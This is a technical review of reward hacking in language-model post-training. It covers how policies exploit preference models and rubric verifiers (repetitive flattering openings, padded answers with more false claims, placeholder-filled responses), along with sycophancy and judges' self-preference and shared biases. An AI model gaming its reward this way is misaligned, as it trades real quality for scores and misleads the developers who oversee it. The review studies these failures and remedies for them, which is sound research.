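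A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect this kind of repetition. "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, but if it earns even a slightly higher score, training keeps making it more common. At a rate of 60%, about six replies in a ten-turn conversation would open the same way. In one test conversation, a patient said that irritation "kinda took over". The policy's reply began with "Okay", recapped the patient's week and offered three exercises in a bulleted list.

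Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties that change during training:

$$\text{reward} = s - \lambda\, n$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score for the response, and $n$ is the number of penalties on the current list that apply to it, according to a judge. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. A response that scores 1.6 but triggers two penalties ends up with 0.6, below a response that scores 1.2 and triggers none.

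Every five steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses with their scores and labels showing which ones training is reinforcing. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to reward, and it can add one penalty to the list of penalties. A smaller model checks every new response against the whole list, and a penalty is dropped once the sampled responses stop triggering it. The counselling run accumulated 20 penalties, for faults such as asking several questions at once or giving an unrequested lecture on how a technique works. The story run accumulated 15, including one for plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. Replies opening with "Okay" spread under Dynalize too, until a penalty explicitly covering them was added.

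With the penalties, the policy peaked at 3.92 on MindEval and finished at 3.80. On EQ-Bench it peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. Both final scores are higher than the policy's best scores with the reward model alone. When responding to the same irritated patient, the Dynalize policy just asked what had happened.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so it may have favoured a policy trained with its own penalties. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models judge the same counselling conversations. Under both judges, the reward-only policy's scores peaked and then declined. The Dynalize policy finished ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. The researchers did not report this check for the stories, so some of the gain there may reflect GLM 5.2's own preferences.

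They also tried two remedies that did not use penalties. In the first, the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation. The reward model's input then included the earlier replies, so it could in principle give a repeated opening a lower score. The MindEval score still rose and then fell. In the second, they added about 15,000 comparisons between a good response and one with a known bad habit to the reward model's training data. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and the MindEval score again rose and then fell. Most of the habits that Dynalize found in a run with the new reward model were different from the earlier ones, so correcting the reward model's known errors had still left unknown ones that the policy could exploit.

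### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric seems harder to exploit, because its criteria are explicit. Each prompt comes with its own list, and each criterion has a weight. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns from the verifier, the language model that checks the criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

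In this formula, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A negative weight marks something undesirable, and a response earns credit for avoiding it.

Suppose a user asks how to stop a nosebleed. The rubric gives 3 points for advising them to lean forward, 2 for saying how long to pinch the nose and 1 for saying when to see a doctor. It gives −2 for advising them to tilt their head back. A response that says to lean forward and when to see a doctor, but not how long to pinch the nose, earns 3 + 1 points. It earns another 2 for avoiding the bad advice, for a total of 6 out of 8 and a reward of 0.75.

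A rubric-based reward can go wrong because the verifier credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. Researchers at Scale AI measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

To isolate the verifier's mistakes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times, changing only the verifier. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of each. The researchers used the panel only for evaluation.

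Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the verifier had newly begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise under the weak verifier.

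The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The verifier accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point required. For example, if a criterion required a treatment and the reason for it, a response could earn full credit by naming only the treatment. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

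The outside benchmark was HealthBench, in which a separate model grades medical answers against rubrics written by physicians. On a scale of 0 to 100, the starting model scored 21.4. With the weak verifier, the model reached 29.3 at step 200 and dropped to 27.7 by step 450. The paper reports this loss as a quarter of the gain, but its scores give about a fifth (1.5 points out of 7.8). With the strong verifier, the score rose to 31.9 at step 350 and was 31.6 at step 450.

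Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, nearly repeated the weak-verifier experiment. They also used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and medical prompts from the same collection, but they trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on HealthBench's hard questions. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to those questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training verifier, kept rising for the same answers and reached 72%.

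The decline was much steeper in science. The policy's score on ResearchQA peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, every response ran to the maximum length, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues argue that a biased outside judge can't explain these curves, because a judge that is always 10 points too harsh would lower the whole curve by 10 points without turning a rise into a fall. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the judge's errors change as the policy's style changes. The placeholder lists make such changing errors a less likely explanation, at least for the science run.

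### What the rubric leaves out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that the policy trained with the strong verifier did well on HealthBench, and that the panel of judges rarely disputed the credit it earned. The panel also compared the policy's medical answers with the starting model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78% when they didn't.

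The judges without the rubric also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics put 90% of their weight on things a response should contain and only 9% on things it should avoid, such as errors. Listing the facts that belong in an answer about a disease is much easier than anticipating every false or irrelevant statement that might appear in one. A policy can therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims also rose. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't test rubrics with more weight on errors.

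The judges' instructions probably widened the gap. Before giving an overall score, the judges had to rate five qualities, including conciseness and relevance. They also had to pay special attention to factual errors and mark down long lists that contained several. Judges with different instructions might have penalised the extra length less. But factual correctness also fell by 0.85 points, which matters in medical answers regardless of how length is judged.

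The result was also much closer on HealthBench's own prompts, where the trained model's answers were shorter. The judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of the 718 prompts where both sets of judges reached a majority verdict. The starting model's average overall rating was 4.64, compared with 4.41 for the trained model. HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to things an answer should contain, so a model that has learned to cover more points will tend to score higher on it. The trained model's answers probably became more complete, as HealthBench shows, but also less accurate and harder to read.

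The overall rating fell less with a stronger verifier, but it still fell. On the medical prompts, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. On the scientific prompts, the corresponding drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even the best of the four policies, the one trained on scientific prompts with the strong verifier, won only 38% of comparisons with its starting model when the judges had no rubric.

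### Better rubrics and changing rubrics

One can try to improve an incomplete rubric before training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric for each prompt, then showed it two strong answers and asked what distinguished them. The model added the difference to the rubric as a new or sharper criterion. In one medical example, two answers tied under the first rubric, but only one met the new criterion, which required saying that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

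They repeated the process with several pairs of answers and used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base. GPT-4.1 also judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model.

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 17.2 | 5.8% | 17.4 |
| First version | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
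| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| One pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

The good answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the excellent ones in the single-pair test came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing good answers hardly improved the rubric, which fits Zhang and colleagues' theory that errors among the best responses are the most harmful. The refined rubrics were better at ranking strong responses in particular. With four varied pairs, the rubric's agreement with GPT-4.1 on strong responses rose from 40% to 48%, counting ties as errors.

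GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to remove the mismatch between the source of the reward and the judge. The first and final rubrics ranked in the same order on HealthBench and PRBench-Finance, which use criteria written by experts, as they did on win rate.

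In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly on both the win rate and the benchmarks. The most refined rubrics delayed this over-optimisation until late in training but did not prevent it.

Yang and colleagues kept the rubrics unchanged but ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. They scored all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. This was meant to stop a superficial trick, such as ending every answer with a tidy summary to look well organised, from earning credit every time.

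Suppose two responses each score 3 points above their group's average, one because of a single 3-point criterion and the other because of three 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both lead by 1.5 points on average. But the variance of the lead is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so the first gets a much noisier signal. Yang and colleagues think this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

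Over steps 400 to 600, the version that ignored 50% of the criteria averaged 57.4% on ResearchQA, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training. It averaged 30.1% on HealthBench's hard questions, compared with 28.2%. The difference persisted in runs of two full passes through the prompts. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

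The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2%, 3 points above ordinary training, and the other averaged 23.1%, no improvement. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, and policies of all three sizes improved in that domain.

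Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement, deleting each with a probability of 50% removes that requirement completely only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tried deleting similar criteria as a group, which raised the average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. This gain is again within the difference between the two repeated runs.

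### Duration, reward quality and the choice of checkpoint

The table lists the runs. HealthBench scores from different studies aren't comparable, because the studies used different questions and training settings, and not all used the same judge.

| Study | Policy | Training reward | Outside benchmark | Peak or main score | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Preference model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 80.9% (step 150) | Lower, no figure given |
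| Baldo and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Preference model | MindEval | 3.69 | 3.37 (step 200) |
| | | Same, with penalties | MindEval | 3.92 | 3.80 (step 200) |
| | | Preference model | EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 58.9 | 54.8 (step 200) |
| | | Same, with penalties | EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 62.1 | 60.5 (step 200) |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Qwen2.5-7B | Rubric, weak verifier | HealthBench | 29.3 (step 200) | 27.7 (step 450) |
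| | | Rubric, strong verifier | HealthBench | 31.9 (step 350) | 31.6 (step 450) |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Rubric | HealthBench-Hard | 31.2% (step 240) | 28.2% (steps 400–600) |
| | | Rubric, 50% dropout | HealthBench-Hard | 31.5% | 30.1% (steps 400–600) |
| | | Rubric | ResearchQA | 67.5% (step 200) | 50.4% (steps 400–600) |
| | | Rubric, 50% dropout | ResearchQA | 69.8% | 57.4% (steps 400–600) |
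| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | First rubric | HealthBench | 30.0 | Early, rapid fall |
| | | Refined rubric | HealthBench | 35.1 | Fall only late |

The weak-verifier policy lost a fifth of its HealthBench gain after its peak but still finished 6 points above the starting model. The main evidence of outright harm is that the judges without a rubric rated even the strong-verifier policies below their starting models.

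Longer training did more damage, but the number of steps is a poor guide to when to stop. The two medical runs with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier peaked at similar steps but had covered their prompts a different number of times. The Scale AI run peaked at step 200, after about two passes through the prompts (475 steps made five passes). Yang and colleagues' run peaked at step 240, after about half a pass (600 steps made 1.3 passes). The Scale AI run also used a learning rate about four times as high. The algorithm matters too, since GRPO had raised the Skywork reward less after 450 steps than DPPO had after 150.

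A better reward raised the peak benchmark score as well as reducing the later decline. Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one added 2.6 points to the best HealthBench score, and refining the rubrics added 5 points in Zhang and colleagues' runs. Dynalize also raised both of its peaks. Rubric dropout raised the peak less, by 0.3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.3 on ResearchQA. A developer who could identify the best checkpoint would therefore get much of dropout's benefit by stopping there. Stopping early would not make up for a poor reward, because the best checkpoint from the worse reward still scored lower than the best one from the better reward.

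The training reward doesn't show which checkpoint is best. In every Scale AI run, it was highest at or near the end of training, even when the panel's scores had peaked much earlier. Frequent testing with a stronger judge works but is expensive. Yang and colleagues put the price of their outside judge at 20 times that of the training verifier.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt. The signal is how much less probable those responses are under the same policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without having them in the prompt. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. In the medical runs with that verifier, choosing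 a checkpoint this way lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score at all three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The method requires a written rubric for each prompt, so it can't be applied directly to a preference model like the one behind the AlpacaEval result.

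## When the reward is about something other than chat quality

Many training runs use narrower rewards than the preference models and rubrics described so far. They reward, for example, correct mathematics, working code, accurate facts or honest statements of confidence. For these runs, a chat benchmark is only a check for side effects.

### Why chat answers change when nobody rewards them

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that makes a correct proof more likely also changes how the model answers a question about houseplants, though usually very slightly.

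The reward also doesn't measure style. A program that checks only the final number gives a clear solution and an unreadable one the same reward if their answers match, but training can still change a model's style when one style happens to be correct more often. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, four in full sentences and four in terse notation, and one of the full-sentence solutions and three of the terse ones are correct. If a correct solution earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, the terse solutions average 0.75 and the full-sentence ones 0.25. GRPO compares each solution's reward with the group average of 0.5, so training makes terse writing more common, and the habit may spread to requests where readers want full sentences.

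Training on mathematics also gives the model no practice at the chat skills it already had. If it gets worse at writing letters of condolence, the reward doesn't fall, so training doesn't correct the loss. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Side effects can also be good, and a model that has learned to check its arithmetic may give better advice about a household budget.

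### The alignment tax

The best-known early case is the reverse, in which training for chat quality lowered scores on other tasks. In 2022 OpenAI used a preference model to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred its answers, but its scores fell on several public language tests, including SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text), and French-to-English translation. OpenAI called this loss an alignment tax.

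The remedy was to rehearse the old task. Alongside the reinforcement learning updates, OpenAI kept training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, which added a third term to the usual objective:

$$\text{reward} \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the weight given to rehearsal on pretraining text. This rehearsal reduced the drops in score on all of these tests without making people like the answers less. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still scored lower on the other three. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty didn't fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, whereas the pretraining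 text covers much more of what the model could do before.

### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to turn descriptions of planning problems into programs that an optimisation solver can run. They used two methods separately, starting from the same model each time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote a program, received the solver's output and revised the program. The reward was the share of its three attempts that gave the right answer.

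| Model | Planning problems | Tool calling | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.79 | 64.75 | 56.50 |
| After fine-tuning | 78.19 | 0.00 | 48.28 |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.48 | 66.80 | 56.11 |

Both methods achieved similar gains on the target task, 12.4 and 13.7 points. The fine-tuned model scored zero on tool calling because it no longer wrote its requests in the syntax the tools accept, but it may still have been able to choose the right tool. Syntax can't explain the 8-point drop on the general language tests, because they are multiple-choice. None of these tests measures chat quality, so the result is only indirect evidence about conversation.

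*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning led to less forgetting than fine-tuning, in models trained for simulated agent tasks. This held on nearly all of the paper's tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, science and code.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some copies learned from examples. Others learned through GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. As the GRPO models got better at the new task, their scores on these benchmarks barely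 changed. The scores of the models trained on examples fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Forgetting correlated with the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

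Reinforcement learning tends to produce a smaller divergence from the starting model than fine-tuning on outside text, because it works with responses the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in plain prose 30% of the time, correctly in formal notation 10% of the time, and incorrectly 60% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and leaves the rest in proportion, the model will use prose 75% of the time and notation 25%. Its divergence from the starting model is then $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92. Fine-tuning on a textbook written entirely in notation could instead take the model to 100% notation, with the same accuracy but a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30.

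Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under some simplifying conditions, policy gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. Distance in the proof is an average over the new policy's responses, as in the example, but their law of forgetting uses an average over the starting model's responses, so the theory and the measurements don't match exactly. The mismatch is probably unimportant, since the distance used in the proof explained 93% of the variation in the image experiment.

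Two further experiments suggest that the divergence matters more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the starting model's own choices caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers performed about as well as GRPO, while a method that learned from both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own responses rather than from penalising mistakes.

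### Reinforcement learning that forgot a lot

The explanation implies only that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning; it could still cause a lot. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) reports heavy forgetting. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, using GRPO in the chat stage with a preference model as the reward. They compared their own method, CoKL, with training without a KL penalty.

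| Model size | Maths before chat training | Maths after, no penalty | Maths after, CoKL | Chat score before | Chat score after, no penalty | Chat score after, CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.9 | 4.1 | 36.4 | −12.9 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 58.6 | 35.0 | 52.5 | −8.9 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| 4 billion | 69.8 | 56.0 | 62.2 | −5.1 | 49.1 | 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost 91% of its mathematical accuracy and the largest lost 20%. Scores stayed stable in *RL's Razor*, but the rewards there were of a different kind. Once all the sampled answers to a maths problem are correct, their rewards are equal and they give GRPO no training signal. A preference model almost always scores one response above another, so training can keep changing the policy. The chat stage was also long, at five to seven passes through the prompts. The study didn't include a model fine-tuned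 on chat examples, which might have forgotten even more.

CoKL starts from the observation that an ordinary KL penalty restrains changes that nobody wants to prevent. Let $z_0$ and $z$ be the chances that the starting model and the trained policy answer a prompt correctly. Let $\pi^+$ be the policy's distribution over correct responses alone and $\pi^-$ its distribution over incorrect ones. The divergence then splits into three parts:

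$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(z_0 \| z) + z_0\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^+ \| \pi^+) + (1 - z_0)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^- \| \pi^-)$$

The first term penalises any change in accuracy, including an improvement, and the last ties the policy to the starting model's mistakes. CoKL keeps only the divergence between the two distributions of correct responses. In the earlier example, where the model starts at 40% accuracy, the optimal accuracy under an ordinary penalty would be 63%, with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Under CoKL it is 100%, with prose still three times as common as notation.

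That calculation assumes the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. In the experiments, the reward applied to chat and the penalty to mathematics, so CoKL worked mainly as rehearsal. Before chat training, the researchers stored each model's answers to 512 maths problems, and they used the correct ones throughout the chat stage. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, CoKL prevented about 75% of the decline in maths performance. Without the term that used the stored answers, it prevented only 4%.

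Training the model to imitate those stored answers preserved mathematics about as well as CoKL, within 0.4 points at every size. Its chat scores were lower than CoKL's by 5.1, 1.4 and 0.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest. So rehearsal accounts for most of the retention, as it did for InstructGPT, and CoKL also lets the model learn somewhat more. A KL penalty that averaged over the policy's responses was much less reliable. With this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.6 in mathematics, compared with 56.0 without any penalty, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the penalty's strength on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

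The chat score in these experiments is the average score that the preference model used in training gave to responses to 250 new prompts, so it isn't an external benchmark. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate 240 responses without seeing the rewards. When it rated two responses to the same prompt differently, the preference model ranked them in the same order 75% of the time. This is some support for the reward, but it doesn't show how much the policies would have improved by an outside judge's ratings.

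Someone training on mathematics could reverse the roles and rehearse chat, but a chat response has no correct answer to check against. The researchers suggest counting a response as correct if its score exceeds a threshold. Errors in the scoring would then affect the rehearsal.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget some of what it knew in the subject it is being trained on. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) describes models that lose the ability to solve some problems while their overall accuracy rises. If a model solves 50 problems out of 100, then learns 20 more and loses 8, its score rises to 62, which doesn't show the 8 losses. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), replay reduced such losses in mathematics and code.

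### Training for factual accuracy

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured both the target and the quality of the answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give long answers with fewer false statements. An automatic checker called VeriScore split each answer into separate claims and looked for evidence for each one in web search results. The full reward was

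$$\frac{F}{T+1} \;+\; \lambda \log(1+F) \;+\; \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that the evidence supports. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer to be better than a reference model's answer to the same question. With 30 supported claims out of 40, the precision term is 0.73. At the weight of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used, winning the comparison is worth about as much as four more supported claims.

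They could train with or without a reward term for general quality by changing the weights. They then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's on six sets of factual questions, using AlpacaEval's prompt.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
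| Fine-tuning, then DPO for precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO: precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO: precision and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO: all three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When the reward covered only precision, the model's precision rose by almost 25 points, but GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers more often than not. Adding a reward for detail improved precision and detail further, but lowered the model's win rate against the starting model to 36.9%. Its answers now contained many true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

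Rewarding answers that won the comparison removed the loss and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. A Llama model judged the comparisons during training and GPT-4o judged the final ones, so the policy hadn't merely learned to produce answers its training judge favoured. But the added term meant the reward no longer covered facts alone, so the result shows that a developer can protect general quality by rewarding it, not that a purely factual reward leaves it unharmed.

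Two of the six sets, one consisting of biography requests, also did much to raise the average win rate to 54.4%. The win rate was 50.4%, which is no real change, on the 241 questions from the instruction collection that AlpacaEval also uses. Every set consists of requests for facts, so these results can't show whether the model became worse at fiction or personal advice.

The comparison with DPO fits the idea that training on a model's current responses harms chat quality less. The DPO model was trained on a fixed set of answer pairs chosen for their difference in precision. It was slightly less precise than the model trained with GRPO for precision alone, and its win rate was almost 6 points lower.

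Chen and colleagues also compared two existing reasoning models with related models that don't reason before answering. They suspect that the training of reasoning models focuses on mathematics and code and neglects facts. QwQ-32B's precision was 13 points below that of Qwen 2.5 32B, yet GPT-4o preferred QwQ-32B's answers 68% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 10 points below DeepSeek-V3's, and its win rate was 55%. These results show that the model that makes more false claims can get the higher chat score. They don't isolate the effect of a mathematical reward, because the models in each pair differ in more than one stage of training.

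Other projects protect chat quality during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a preference model's score and a penalty for excessive length to its factual reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise, and uses a KL penalty to preserve the good answers the model already gave. This reward scores all fully correct answers the same, so it doesn't directly favour any style, but it does favour answers that make fewer claims. The KL penalty has to be strong enough to counteract this. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is fully correct 36% of the time and one with 5 claims 77% of the time.

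### Calibration and sycophancy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A developer could train for this by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The penalty for a wrong answer would be 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The model would learn to express more doubt on the kinds of questions it often gets wrong. That might help readers, but it could lower the model's chat-quality score if the judge scores confident answers higher.

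Ordinary chat training, by contrast, tends to worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which documented that RLHF damaged calibration. They also found no calibration results in public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Damage to calibration from alignment training could therefore go unnoticed even as published scores improve.

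*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) addresses sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. It trains models to give the same answer whether or not the user has suggested a wrong one. To check whether this reduced ability, the researchers used accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model could keep its MMLU score while its replies to ordinary requests became blunter or less helpful.

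## When the benchmark's judge shares the reward's biases

A benchmark with its own prompts and judge can still make the same mistakes as the training reward, because the judge and the reward model are usually both language models trained on similar text and similar human preferences. A bias towards length, which Hu and colleagues studied, is one mistake they can share.

### A worked model

Let $Q$ be the quality of a policy's responses and $s$ the strength of some stylistic feature, such as a confident tone. Suppose that the reward model and the benchmark's judge both like this feature, the reward model somewhat more:

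$$\text{reward} = Q + 0.8\,s \qquad\qquad \text{benchmark} = Q + 0.5\,s$$

If training lowers quality by 0.2 and raises $s$ by 1, the reward rises by 0.6 and the benchmark score by 0.3. The developer sees both scores rise and wrongly concludes that the model has improved.

Adding prompts to the benchmark wouldn't help. It would reduce random noise, so the developer would become more certain of the 0.3-point gain. In principle, one could recover the true change from the two scores, because they weight $s$ differently:

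$$\Delta Q = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.6}{0.8 - 0.5} = -0.2$$

In practice, nobody knows the weights, and scorers share many such features. If the weights were equal, the two scores would always change by the same amount, so no calculation could separate quality from style.

The judge can also have the opposite bias. Suppose $s$ measures how casual the tone is and the judge prefers formal prose, so the benchmark is $Q - 0.5\,s$. If training raises quality by 0.3 and $s$ by 1, the reward rises by 1.1 and the benchmark falls by 0.2. This result looks just like reward hacking, although the responses are better.

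### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so shared training may not explain all of the excess agreement. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

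Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the effect was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because the judge rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. If a policy becomes more accurate than its judge, its score could therefore understate its improvement.

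*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges tended to give higher scores to models that behaved more like them, including models from other companies. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, and the relationship remained significant after controlling for the models' accuracy.

### Self-preference

LLM judges also tend to favour their own responses, a bias called self-preference. It is hard to measure because a judge's own response may be the better one. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. Twelve models wrote responses and judged one another's. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it passed a response that had failed a criterion, then divided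 the rate for its own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most judges had ratios significantly above 1 on coding problems, but only two did on instruction-following prompts. GPT-5's ratio on coding problems was 20, which sounds worse than it is because GPT-5 judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, so the ratio compares two low error rates.

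Programs can't check most of the medical criteria in HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. GPT-5 overrated itself by more than 4 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 11, relative to how they rated other models. The Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. In a separate test on instruction following, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two responses, as they do in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, than when they checked criteria.

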